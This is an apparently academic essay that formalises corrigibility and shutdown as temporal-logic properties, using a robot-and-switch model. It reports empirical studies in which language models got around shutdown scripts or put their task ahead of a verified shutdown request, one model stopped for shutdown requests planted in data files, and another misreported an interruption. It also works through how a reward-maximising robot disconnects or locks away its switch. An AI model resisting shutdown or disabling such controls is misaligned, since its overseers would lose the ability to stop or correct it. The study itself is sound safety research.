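# Formalizing corrigibility and option preservation as properties over possible futures

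## Corrigibility and the tree of possible futures

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by the humans responsible for it, without manipulating them. Developers may give a system the wrong goals, and the usual remedy is to stop it and correct its goals. This is easy with most software, but a system that can plan, act on its surroundings and predict its operators might be able to interfere. The remedy would then depend partly on how the system behaves when people try to stop or change it.

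*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion and listed four requirements. A corrigible system must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new subsystems or rewrites itself.

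Corrigibility requires that people be able to shut a system down, and an ability is harder to check than an act. The record of what a system did includes any lies it told, but if nobody tried to shut it down last year, that year's record does not settle whether anybody could have. A formal definition must therefore choose between a condition on what happens and a condition on what could happen.

Soares and colleagues made the problem precise for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and they wanted a function with these features:

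1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives no incentive to press the button or otherwise cause a press.
4. It gives an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent pursues its normal goal, the programmers' first and possibly flawed attempt to say what they want.

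They knew of no function that has all five. One difficulty is deciding how much utility the agent should get for obeying the button. They proved that if it gets too little, it does better by giving something up to make a press less likely, for instance by deceiving the programmers. If it gets too much, it does better by causing a press, perhaps by doing harm until someone reacts. Utility indifference balances the two cases exactly, but it leaves the agent unwilling to give up anything to keep its successors obedient. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), one of several later attempts at a definition, argues that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent, since a system that people can stop may do them no good, and they may be unable to stop one that helps them.

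### Why a system with a goal may resist shutdown

The classic argument for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown doesn't assume a survival instinct. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One is self-preservation, because a system achieves less of almost any objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Stuart Russell's version of the argument, that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The same reasoning applies to changes of goal. An agent that maximises one utility function will rate a switch to another badly by its current function, even if it knows that its programmers meant the other one all along.

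Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to this argument because an agent may have many goals, and some, such as respect for what people want, count against resisting shutdown. Showing that survival helps with one goal does not show that it helps with the whole set once the agent has weighed them. He also separates what an agent prefers from what it prefers given a request. For example, his dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but when told to drop it, the dog would rather drop it. The logic of the objection seems right. The classic argument applies to agents whose objective gives too little weight to the request, and whether trained systems are like that is an empirical question.

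The evidence so far on whether models resist shutdown is mixed. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models got around the script between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting once the prompt explained how to allow the shutdown. Confusion about conflicting instructions may therefore explain much of the original effect.

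Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, removed some of that ambiguity. They cut recorded work sessions at ten points, inserted a shutdown request at each, and gave the model a way to check that the request came from the authorised operator. In 63,000 tests of seven current models, the rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of terminal tasks and 1.4% on real developers' sessions. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the terminal tasks. These rates are low, but doubt about who was asking doesn't explain all the failures, since 60.8% of those on the developers' sessions followed a successful check of the signature. In about a quarter of the failures in those sessions, the model said that the task took priority. This is the reasoning the coffee argument describes, although a model's stated reasons may not be what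 caused its behaviour.

The same experiments also show why the definition of corrigibility mentions the *responsible* humans. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and planted shutdown requests inside data files, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, which is a separate fault because it lets anyone who can edit a file stop the model.

### States, policies, paths and trees

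Describing what a system could do requires a model of its options. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards, usually uses a Markov decision process (MDP). *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there.

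A policy specifies which action, or which mix of actions, an agent takes in each state. A path is an infinite sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …. Its return is the discounted sum R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …. If γ = 0.9, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%. The value of a policy from a state is the average return over the paths the policy produces from there.

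The tree of continuations from a state has a branch to each possible next state, then branches from each of those states, and so on. Every path from the original state is one route through the tree. A tree may include every action available to the agent or only the actions that some fixed policy takes. This choice matters because a statement can be true of the smaller tree and false of the larger one.

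The robot-and-switch model is about the smallest example in which these distinctions bear on shutdown. It has three states.

- **Connected.** The human moves first and may press the button, which leads to Off. If the human does not press, the robot either works, earns 1 and stays in Connected, or disconnects the switch, earns 0 and moves to Disconnected.
- **Disconnected.** The button does nothing. The robot works and earns 1 per step for ever.
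- **Off.** This state is permanent and earns 0.

The model has a close precedent in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), where an agent on a small grid must pass through a corridor cell to reach a goal worth 50 points. Half the time that cell freezes the agent, which then loses a point per step until the episode ends. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption but requires a detour. Using the button earns the most reward, but the designers wanted an agent that ignores it.

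Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of this grid. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the best possible hidden safety score. But when the researchers read its runs, they found that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that the item "must have been picked up". The score measures only what happened in the runs, where a misreading and a willingness to accept interruption look the same.

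### Always, eventually, on all paths, on some path

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time. Two of its operators describe a single path. For a condition p that is true or false of a state, such as "off", F p ("eventually p") is true of a path when p holds at some state on it, and G p ("always p") when p holds at every state on it. Two more operators, A ("on all paths") and E ("on some path"), describe the tree by turning a statement about paths into one about the state where those paths begin. Emerson and Halpern (1985) define the operators this way in *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time*, and study the computation tree logic (CTL) of Clarke and Emerson, in which each path operator is paired with an A or an E.

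Each path includes the present state. When the tree contains every available move, the four pairings give the following results in the robot-and-switch model.

| Formula | In words | Connected | Disconnected | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF off | some continuation reaches Off | true | false | true |
| AF off | every continuation reaches Off | false | false | true |
| EG not-off | some continuation never reaches Off | true | true | false |
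| AG not-off | no continuation ever reaches Off | false | true | false |

A working robot earns 1 per step in both Connected and Disconnected. If the human happened not to press, an observer who watched the robot for an hour in each state would see the same behaviour and the same reward. The two states differ in the row for EF off.

These operators ignore how probable each possible future is. Suppose the human presses with probability 0.1 at each step and the robot always works. The chance that the robot is still running is about 12% after 20 steps and about 0.5% after 50, and it approaches zero as the number of steps grows. Yet AF off remains false in Connected, because A ranges over all paths, including the one on which the human never presses.

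### What the reward favours

Keep the press probability at 0.1 per step and set the discount factor to 0.9. Suppose the human has just declined to press and it is the robot's turn. Let V be the value of working now and at every later turn. The robot earns 1 at once. With probability 0.9 it gets another turn in the same position, and with probability 0.1 the human presses and it earns nothing more:

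V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V + 0.1 × 0) = 1 + 0.81V

This gives V = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. If the robot disconnects instead, it earns 0 now and 1 at every later step. An endless stream of 1s at this discount is worth 10, but here it starts one step late, so disconnecting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Delay does not help either, because working once more and disconnecting at the next turn is worth 1 + 0.81 × 9, or 8.29. A robot that maximises this reward disconnects the switch at its first opportunity, though the reward includes no term for the switch.

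The result holds for a wide range of numbers. Disconnecting the switch gives up one step's reward but removes the ongoing risk of a press, so it is the better choice whenever the press probability exceeds 1/81, or about 1.2%. With the press probability back at 0.1, disconnecting is better for any discount factor above roughly 0.76. Turner and colleagues' theorems on power-seeking concern how widely this pattern holds across reward functions.

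A more important assumption is that the human presses at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that can take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If the human lets the action through with a fixed probability q, waiting is worth qU, which is never more than the larger of U and 0. If the human instead blocks exactly the harmful actions, and the robot is unsure whether U is positive, waiting is the best choice. For example, if an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8, acting at once is worth 1 on average, while waiting for a human who blocks the bad case is worth 5. The values 5.26 and 9 were calculated for a robot that treats a press as a random event rather than as evidence about what the human wants.

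Researchers dispute how far a system's uncertainty can make it accept being turned off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves note that the incentive to wait for the human weakens as the human makes more mistakes. For example, a toddler should not be able to switch off a self-driving car. Soares and colleagues had a deeper worry, that a system can be uncertain within a framework the programmers got wrong while remaining certain of the framework itself. A system tasked with maximising everyone's inner satisfaction may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants do this better, but it will still resist people who try to turn it off because they object to the drugs.

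### Three ways to state the demand

One way to require that the robot stay correctable is to impose a condition on each path that whenever the human presses the button, the robot is off at the next step. Each path by itself either meets or breaks this condition. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the standard language for such conditions, and a system satisfies an LTL formula when all its paths do. A path on which the robot disconnects the button at once and the human never presses it again meets the condition, even though the human has lost the ability to turn the robot off.

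A designer can also change the reward, for example by adding a penalty for disconnecting, and let the robot maximise the total. In the model as it stands, any penalty above 3.74 makes working the better choice. If the human presses the button half the time, the penalty has to exceed 7.18.

The remaining option is to require of the tree that every state the system can reach has some continuation that leads to Off. In CTL this is AG EF off. This condition doesn't specify who causes the shutdown. Specifying that requires treating the human's press as a choice rather than a chance event. The model then becomes what Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, call a turn-based game, in which the current state determines whose move it is. Skalse and Abate call tasks "modal" when they depend on what is possible along a path as well as on what occurs. Their example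 is the instruction that a robot should always be *able* to return to its starting state, which a robot can follow without ever going back.

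## "Shutdown always remains reachable" and who can bring it about

AG EF off requires that Off always stay reachable. The same condition matters for goals other than shutdown, and van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, call any goal that stays reachable in this way an AGEF property. In a finite model, a program can test for it by searching backwards from Off:

1. Start with the set that contains only Off.
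2. Add every state with a move into the set. Connected qualifies, because the human can press the button there.
3. Repeat until no more states qualify. Disconnected has only one move, which leads back to itself, so it never joins. The finished set holds exactly the states where EF off is true.
4. List the states that the system can reach from its starting state and check that all of them are in the set. From Connected the robot can disconnect the switch, so the list includes Disconnected, which is not in the set.

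AG EF off is therefore false in Connected. This seems right, since off can't be reached from Disconnected. If the designers removed the robot's option to disconnect the switch, the formula would become true.

Suppose we add an edge to the model that lets the robot turn itself off in Disconnected. The backward search then picks up Disconnected in its first pass, and AG EF off is true everywhere. But the human has no more control than before, because the button still does nothing in Disconnected and only the robot can choose to take the new edge.

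### Human choice, chance and the robot's alternatives

The tree may fork at a state because the human has a choice, the robot has a choice, or something happens by chance. CTL treats all these forks alike, but how useful AG EF off is in practice depends heavily on what causes them.

If chance decided every move, the formula would guarantee shutdown. Van Glabbeek and Höfner proved that in a finite system where each available move has some fixed positive probability, a goal is reached with probability 1 exactly when it is an AGEF property, whatever those probabilities are. Their proof uses "strong fairness", the assumption that a move which is available infinitely often also occurs infinitely often. A state's distance is the number of moves on its shortest route to the goal. A run that never ends in a finite system must visit some state infinitely often. If that state is at distance n, a move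 to some state at distance n − 1 is available infinitely often, so it occurs infinitely often. Repeating the argument shows that the run reaches distance 0, which is the goal.

AG EF off is true of the environment in Disconnected, but whether the robot turns off depends on how it chooses its actions. If it turned itself off with a probability of 1% at each step, the chance that it was still running after 500 steps would be about 0.7%. A robot that maximises reward never takes the edge to Off, because working earns reward and turning off earns none.

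Van Glabbeek and Höfner have a similar example, in which Bob keeps phoning Alice. Each time, she could answer or do something else, so strong fairness implies that she eventually answers. But Alice may have broken up with Bob and never pick up. Van Glabbeek and Höfner regard fairness assumptions as unwarranted by default, but accept them in special cases, such as a protocol that keeps resending messages over an unreliable channel.

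Even truly random choices may not guarantee shutdown when the number of states is infinite. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (van Glabbeek, 2019) points out that a probability of success can stay positive but shrink so fast that success never becomes certain. For example, if the robot's chance of turning itself off is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on, shutdown is possible at every step but has a probability of 1/2 of never happening.

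In a finite model, chance makes the formula too easy to satisfy. If the robot in Disconnected has a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal fault at each step, AG EF off becomes true even though nobody can stop the robot. Every physical machine may break down, so a modeller could make the formula true of any robot by including wear and tear.

AG EF off expresses what corrigibility needs only if the branches that lead to shutdown are the human's choices, because the human can then take them when there is a reason to. Shutdown can be far from certain in that case without this being a problem, since people usually want the robot to keep working.

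Often nobody knows what determines which branch is taken at a fork. Van Glabbeek advises treating the choice as made by something we can't control, which might choose the wrong branch every time. Computer scientists call this demonic choice. It seems the prudent reading for a robot whose policy nobody has inspected. Under this reading, a path to Off should not count if it depends on the robot's cooperation.

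### What changes once the robot has a policy

So far the tree has included every move the robot could make, but a particular robot's policy removes some of them. For example, the robot that can turn itself off might disconnect the switch on its first turn and then work forever. The environment still has an edge from Disconnected to Off, but this robot never takes it. AG EF off is therefore true in the environment's full tree but false in the tree that this robot's policy leaves.

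Fixing the robot's policy can also make a false formula true. In the original model, AG EF off is false because the robot could disconnect the switch. A robot whose policy is to always work never disconnects it, so the formula is true of the tree that remains. Pruning can change the result in either direction because AG requires a condition to hold on all branches, which pruning can only make easier to satisfy, while EF off requires at least one branch that leads to off, which pruning can only make harder to satisfy.

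The same problem arises in software engineering, where it is known from refinement. A specification usually permits a range of behaviours, and an implementation refines it by keeping only some of them. A condition on single runs still holds after refinement, because if every permitted run meets it, so does every run that remains. Mantel (2001) notes that safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens) are preserved by most standard forms of refinement, but properties about the flow of secret information in general are not.

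*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general theory. A trace property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so whether a system satisfies a hyperproperty can depend on its runs taken together. A hyperproperty may hold for a set of runs but fail for a subset. Kestrel's *Hyperproperties Project* explains that this is why a secure system can have an insecure refinement. "Off always remains possible" can also be lost in refinement. A specification that lets the robot in Disconnected either work or turn itself off passes the test, but a program that always works is a legitimate refinement of that specification and fails it.

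One remedy is to forbid the implementation from dropping any behaviour that the specification allows. For compilers, *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019) shows that preserving every hyperproperty amounts to giving the compiled program exactly the behaviours of its source, whereas ordinary correctness only forbids adding new ones. The paper is about programs in general, and the remedy would be too strong for a robot, because if the specification permitted the robot to disconnect the switch, every implementation would have to keep that option. It would be better to let the implementation drop the robot's moves, require it to keep the human's, and choose a formula that still holds when the robot's moves are dropped.

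### Lamport's objection

Leslie Lamport thinks that possibility is never a correctness property. In *Proving Possibility Properties* (1998), he considers the property that a user can press the q key and that a q may then appear on the screen. He sees no need to prove this, because two ordinary conditions cover everything the user cares about: no q appears unless someone types it, and if someone types it, a q eventually appears.

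Lamport's later comments on *Proving Possibility Properties* use the example of a cash machine. The customer needs a guarantee that pressing the right buttons in the right order *must* produce the money. People may say instead that it should be possible for a customer to withdraw money, but this is too weak, because it is also possible for Lamport to withdraw money without having an account if a meteorite hits the machine.

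Lamport concedes that possibility properties are useful for testing a model. He came to this view after learning, to his surprise, that Bob Kurshan, whose judgement he respected, regularly verified them with a model checker (a program that tests a model against a formula). To reason about a cash machine, for example, an engineer also has to model its user, and the model would be wrong if that user could never press a button. Lamport (2025) keeps to this position in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*. He holds that knowing something might happen, with no idea how probable it is, has almost no practical use, but that if a system doesn't control when its users type, an accurate model should always allow them to type.

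The objection seems right about AG EF off as it stands, since the meteorite is the same kind of case as the fatal fault in the robot's hardware. Lamport's replacement is that the customer can do something that guarantees a result whatever the machine does, which is still a claim about what someone can bring about. It also assumes that the customer can reach the buttons. The modeller can safely assume this for a cash machine, which has no way of keeping people away, but a capable robot might have many ways of keeping people from its off switch. Whether they can still press it then depends on the robot, so the condition that Lamport uses to check a model becomes a requirement on the system.

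A defender of Lamport could reply that an ordinary safety property is enough. His book distinguishes two readings of "always possible". In the first, the action is available in every reachable state. In the second, which he calls "always eventually possible", some sequence of steps leads from every reachable state to one where the action is available. The first reading is stricter and needs no branching. In the robot-and-switch model, it amounts to "the switch is connected or the robot is off", which an observer can check along each path. This works well when the designers can list in advance everything that shutdown depends on. But if the robot could also lock the door to the control room, it could remove the human's ability to stop it while the switch stayed connected and the condition remained true.

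No LTL formula expresses the weaker reading for all systems at once, but Lamport's 1998 paper gives a method for proving it for one system at a time. His example has two counters, x and y, that start at 0. Each step changes x by one in either direction or, when x is 0, may change y by one instead. To show that y = 17 always remains possible, he restricts the choices so that x moves towards 0 and y moves towards 17 whenever it can. He then shows that y must reach 17 under the restriction, and that the restriction can begin after any finite sequence of steps. A similar proof about a robot may restrict the choice at any fork in the tree, whether that choice is the human's or the robot's. If it restricts only the human's choices, it contains a plan the human can follow to shut the robot down. If it restricts any of the robot's choices, it shows only that shutdown would follow if the robot cooperated.

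*Proving What's Possible* (Computer Things, 2026), a more recent defence of possibility properties, gives the example of a man who can't shut down his computer because the system preferences keep interrupting. Lamport can easily answer that the computer breaks an ordinary rule about responding to requests, since the man asked for a shutdown and it did not follow. A machine on which nobody gets as far as requesting a shutdown is harder for him to explain this way.

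### A strategy for the human

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) replaces "on some path" with a statement about which agents can force which outcomes. A strategy for a group of agents specifies what each of them does in each state. The formula ⟨⟨G⟩⟩F off is true in a state when the group G has a strategy such that every path consistent with it reaches Off, whatever everyone else does. As Bozzelli and Murano (2017) note in *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking*, CTL's two path quantifiers are the extreme cases, with E corresponding to all the agents acting together and A to a group with no members. EF off is therefore the same as ⟨⟨human, robot⟩⟩F off. It counts the robot as a member of the group, which is why it became true when the robot gained the power to turn itself off.

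The repaired formula is AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off. To evaluate it, we split Connected into one state for the human's turn and one for the robot's, then build a set of states by searching backwards from Off again. We add a state where the human moves if at least one move leads into the set, and a state where the robot moves only if all its moves do.

On the human's turn in Connected, the human can guarantee shutdown by pressing the switch. On the robot's turn, the human cannot guarantee it, because the robot can move to Disconnected. The human cannot guarantee shutdown from Disconnected either, even if an extra edge lets the robot turn itself off there, because the robot can also keep working. AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off is therefore false both in the original model and in the one with the extra edge. If the robot has no way to disconnect the switch, its turn always leads back to the human's, and the formula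 is true.

This formula still holds after a refinement deletes some of the robot's moves, whereas AG EF off can fail. The human has fewer responses to overcome and fewer states to consider, so a strategy that worked before still works. The implementation must keep the human's moves and leave the robot at least one move wherever it is its turn.

Module checking, which Bozzelli and Murano study, offers a way to keep the CTL formula without relying on the robot to cooperate. It requires a formula to be true of every tree that remains after someone prunes one party's choices, as long as each state keeps at least one move. That party is normally the system's environment, but here it is the robot. AG EF off then fails for the robot that can turn itself off, because one of the pruned trees lacks that move. In a turn-based game with full information and no chance, this test agrees with AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F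 off, since in any state either the human can force Off or the robot can avoid it forever. Module checking CTL formulas takes exponential time in general, but for a formula of fixed size it takes only polynomial time in the size of the model.

Whichever test the designers use, they must decide whether to apply it to all the robot's possible moves or only to those its policy takes. Applying AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off to all possible moves tests the robot's engineering, so a robot that could disconnect the switch fails even if its policy never does so. Applying it only to the policy's moves tests behaviour, which is what corrigibility is mainly about, but passing the engineering test is worth more because the result still holds if training changes the policy.

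The formula's author must also decide whether chance counts as the human's opponent or ally. If chance is an opponent, a button that fails once in a million presses gives the human no strategy that guarantees shutdown, because the button might fail every time. If chance is an ally, a possible meteorite strike again counts as a way to shut the system down. Probabilistic versions of the formula avoid this choice by requiring the human's strategy to succeed with at least a set probability.

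The operator A ranges over the human's moves as well as the machine's, so AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off is false if the human can discard the off switch. Whether this is a defect depends on the case. People may have good reasons to give up control of a space probe, and a formula meant to constrain only the machine should exclude states that the human knowingly entered.

ATL can also express which humans should have this power. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, observe that most requirements on what a system should do concern what its authorised users can achieve, while many security requirements concern what everyone else cannot achieve. For the robot, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off should therefore be true in every reachable state and ⟨⟨stranger⟩⟩F off should be false. A model that stops whenever a data file contains a shutdown request would fail the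 second condition.

### A time limit

F off puts no limit on how long shutdown may take. Suppose that after a press the robot finishes what it is doing and stops 1,000 steps later. AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off is true because the human has a strategy that leads to Off, but the harm the human wanted to prevent may happen before the robot stops.

The obvious repair is to require that the human can force Off within k moves. ATL can express this with its existing operators. The human can force Off within zero moves if the robot is already off, and within k moves if the robot is already off or the human can force a next state from which they can force Off within k − 1 moves. For a robot that leaves the switch alone, k = 2 is enough, because the human can press the switch either immediately or after the robot's next move. The robot that finishes its job first fails this requirement for any k below 1,000.

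A time limit also lets an observer detect violations. Observation alone can never show that a running robot will not eventually stop, since it might stop tomorrow. Lamport explains that a requirement for something to happen within a fixed time is a safety property, so a run that violates it does so at a definite moment.

The limit should depend on the situation. A self-driving car on a motorway needs some seconds to pull over, and cutting its power at once would be worse. Thorstad similarly revises the shutdown problem, stating it relative to specified circumstances because the desirable shutdown behaviour may vary with them.

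Setting limits in seconds rather than moves creates a technical problem. A model may allow infinitely many steps before a full second has passed, for example if the first takes half a second, the next a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. A one-second deadline never arrives on such a path, so nothing on the path can miss it. Lamport's remedy is to check that time can always advance past any given point, which is itself a possibility property of the model and one he considers important.

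### Every request followed by shutdown

A human may be able to reach Off even if the robot disobeys. Suppose the robot ignores the shutdown button, but the human can pull a fuse at any turn. Then AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off is true, even with a limit of two moves for reaching Off. But the robot doesn't do what Soares and colleagues wanted, which was to shut down when someone presses the button.

Obedience is usually stated as a response rule, AG(request → AF off), where "request" is true of a state when the human has just pressed the button. The rule requires that every continuation after a request reaches Off. Engineers often add time limits. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) uses an example in which every request during the first 5 time units must get an acknowledgement within 10 units. A robot that ignores its button violates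 the response rule. So does a robot that disconnects the switch, because the human can still press the button in Disconnected and nothing happens.

If a robot instead locks the button away, nobody can press it afterwards, so no request goes unanswered and the response rule is true. If that robot may later turn itself off, AG EF off is true as well. Both formulas can therefore be true when the human has no control.

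Logicians call this kind of success vacuous. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) illustrates it with a formula of the same form, which is true of any system that never produces a request. A standard test replaces part of the formula and checks whether the result changes. Replacing AF off with "false" gives AG(request → false), which means that no request ever occurs. If this is also true of the robot, the original rule is vacuously true. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that commercial model checkers now routinely run such tests, but that no equivalent exists for the hand-written checks in the software around AI agents.

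The standard test is too weak for a robot that acts after the start. In the robot-and-switch model, the human moves first and may press the button before the robot has done anything. Some path therefore contains a request, so the model passes the test. But if the human doesn't press the button on that turn, the robot locks it away, and the rule then holds trivially because the human can no longer make a request. The designers need the stronger condition AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F request, which requires that the human can still make a request from every state the system can reach.

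Under this clause the human can force a request, and under the response rule every continuation after a request reaches Off. Together, the two conditions imply AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off. The robot with the fuse is a counterexample to the converse.

The loophole matters in practice because automatic methods find it. In reactive synthesis, a program builds a system from a specification of the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) explains that a system which stops its environment from meeting the assumptions counts as correct, and gives a method that excludes such solutions. Synthesis can produce such a system without being designed to obstruct the environment, because breaking the assumptions makes the implication true. A robot that learns to satisfy a response rule could arrive at the same solution.

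*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes two of the repairs that synthesis researchers have proposed, one stronger than the other. A "best effort" system may force the assumptions to fail only if no other system could achieve the guarantees while leaving the assumptions possible to meet. An "assumption preserving" system never prevents the environment from meeting them. The robot that locks the button away fails even the weaker standard, because a robot that leaves the button alone obeys every request and keeps requests possible. The stronger standard is met whenever the environment can meet the assumptions regardless of what the system does. This condition is the same as the ability clause, with the human in the place of the environment.

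Thorstad divides the shutdown problem in a similar way. His agent must shut down when someone requests it, and must not *try* to prevent requests. He leaves out the ban on causing requests that some other versions include, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. An agent can meet his second condition and still violate the ability clause, or the reverse. A robot that breaks the button by accident has not tried to prevent a request, but the human can no longer make one. A robot that tries to lock the button away and fails violates his condition but leaves the human's ability intact, though its operators would surely want to know about the attempt. The ability clause also still holds when the robot has talked the human out of pressing the button, so it does not protect against manipulation.

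### What the human can tell apart

The strategies so far are allowed to depend on the exact state of the system, but a working robot looks the same in Connected and Disconnected. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (Tabatabaei and Jamroga, 2023) sets out the usual way to model this uncertainty. The model lists which states an agent cannot tell apart, and the agent's strategy must choose the same action in all of them. The strategy must also succeed from every state the agent considers possible, not only the actual one.

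Under this definition, the human may lack the ability to bring about shutdown even when the switch is connected. Pressing the switch would work, but the human can't rule out being in Disconnected, where pressing it would fail, and so has no strategy that is sure to succeed from both states. A lamp that shows whether the switch is connected would solve the problem, provided the robot cannot tamper with the lamp.

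This version suits decisions that people make beforehand, such as whether to let the robot start a dangerous job, where they need to know that the button works. It may seem too strict here, since pressing the button would in fact stop the robot. If the only question is whether a press would stop the robot now, the version with full information is better.

Whether a human can shut a robot down can depend as much on what they remember as on what they see. Suppose there are two identical shutdown buttons, one live and one dead, and the robot wired them while nobody was watching. A human with full information presses the live one. A human who cannot tell which is live, and whose choice depends only on what is in view, presses the same button every time, so under one of the two wirings they never shut the robot down. A human who remembers what they have tried can press one button and then the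 other, which takes at most one extra press. That extra press may take too long if the time limit is tight, and memory doesn't help if a wrong press disables the panel.

These refinements make verification much harder. The backward search for AG EF off takes time polynomial in the size of the model. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2023) reports that with limited information, the problem ranges up to PSPACE-complete even for agents without memory, so no efficient general method is known. For a single agent with perfect memory, it is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially. For a team whose members have perfect memory but limited information, it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. This last case applies when several operators share responsibility for a robot and see different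 screens.

The table applies the formulas to seven robots, with a fully informed human and a time limit of two moves. "May" means the robot is free to take the action or not. The time-limited ability and the response rule are both true only of the robot that leaves the switch alone.

| Robot | AG EF off | AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off | The same, within two moves | AG(request → AF off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
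| Always works and leaves the switch alone | true | true | true | true |
| May disconnect the switch | false | false | false | false |
| May disconnect the switch, then may turn itself off | true | false | false | false |
| May lock the button away | false | false | false | true |
| May lock the button away, then may turn itself off | true | false | false | true |
| Stops 1,000 steps after a press | true | true | false | true |
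| Ignores the button, but the human can pull a fuse | true | true | true | false |

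## What path-based and reward-based objectives cannot state

No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF off, which requires that Off be reachable from every state the system can reach. Suppose one system starts out running and at each step can either keep running or move to Off, where it stays. A second system starts out running and can only keep running. The first system satisfies AG EF off and the second does not. But a system satisfies an LTL formula exactly when all its paths do, and the second system's only path is also a path of the first, so the second satisfies every LTL formula that the first does.

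1. Suppose some LTL formula is true of exactly the systems that have AG EF off.
2. The first system has this property, because it can move to Off at any time. The formula is therefore true of all its paths, including the one on which it runs forever.
3. That path is the only path of the second system, so the formula is true of the second system as well.
4. But the second system can never reach Off, so AG EF off is false of it. This contradicts the supposition.

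Step 3 relies on a fact that *Model-Checking* (Kfoury, 2018) presents as the standard tool for such proofs: if one system's paths are a subset of another's, every LTL formula true of the larger system is also true of the smaller. This is also why path-based conditions still hold when a system is refined.

The result goes back to Lamport's *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"* (1980), which uses a similar pair of systems that differ by one path. In the smaller system, a run that starts in a certain bad state stays there forever. The larger system adds a path from that state to a good one. Lamport counts a branching-time formula as valid for a system only if it is true in every state, so "the good state is reachable" is valid only for the larger system.

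The proof uses only one fact about LTL, that a system passes when each of its paths passes. It therefore also applies to an auditor who judges complete logs one at a time and approves the system if every possible log is acceptable, however sophisticated those judgements are.

Judging all the possible logs together may help, depending on what they record. If the logs record only "running" or "off", the robot that leaves its switch alone and the one that may disconnect it have exactly the same possible logs, since each may run forever or run for some number of steps and then be off. No condition on the set of logs can separate them, although AG EF off is true of the first robot and false of the second. If the logs also record whether the switch is connected, the two sets differ, and a robot's full set of logs is enough to determine whether Off always stays reachable.

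### A formula for one system

Lamport avoids the problem by including the system's specification, Π, in the formula. *Proving Possibility Properties* defines a formula that is true of a path if Π does not allow the path, or if every finite beginning of the path has some continuation that Π allows and on which P eventually holds. "Always possibly P" is true of the system exactly when this formula is true of every path.

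This doesn't contradict the proof, because the two systems above get different formulas. On the path that runs forever, the first system's formula is true, since that system could have gone to Off at any point, while the second system's formula is false.

In the robot-and-switch model, AG EF off is equivalent to the LTL formula G not-Disconnected. But such a formula can fail to rule out a new way for the robot to prevent shutdown, as the control-room door example showed. It can also become too strict. If the designers add a fuse that the human can pull in Disconnected, the formula still forbids that state, though it is now harmless. After either change, someone has to work out again which states are dead ends.

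Lamport remarked in 1980 that equivalence in a single system is "not an interesting concept". Any formula is either true or false of a given system, so it is equivalent there to "true" or "false". The 1998 formula is still useful, because an engineer can try to prove it without knowing in advance whether it is true. *Proving Possibility Properties* shows that the proof method is relatively complete, meaning it can prove every true property of this kind if the ordinary, non-temporal facts about the system's steps are provable. The lack of a general LTL formula is therefore a fairly small problem for an engineer with one finished design, but it matters more to a developer or regulator who wants to write one requirement for many different systems.

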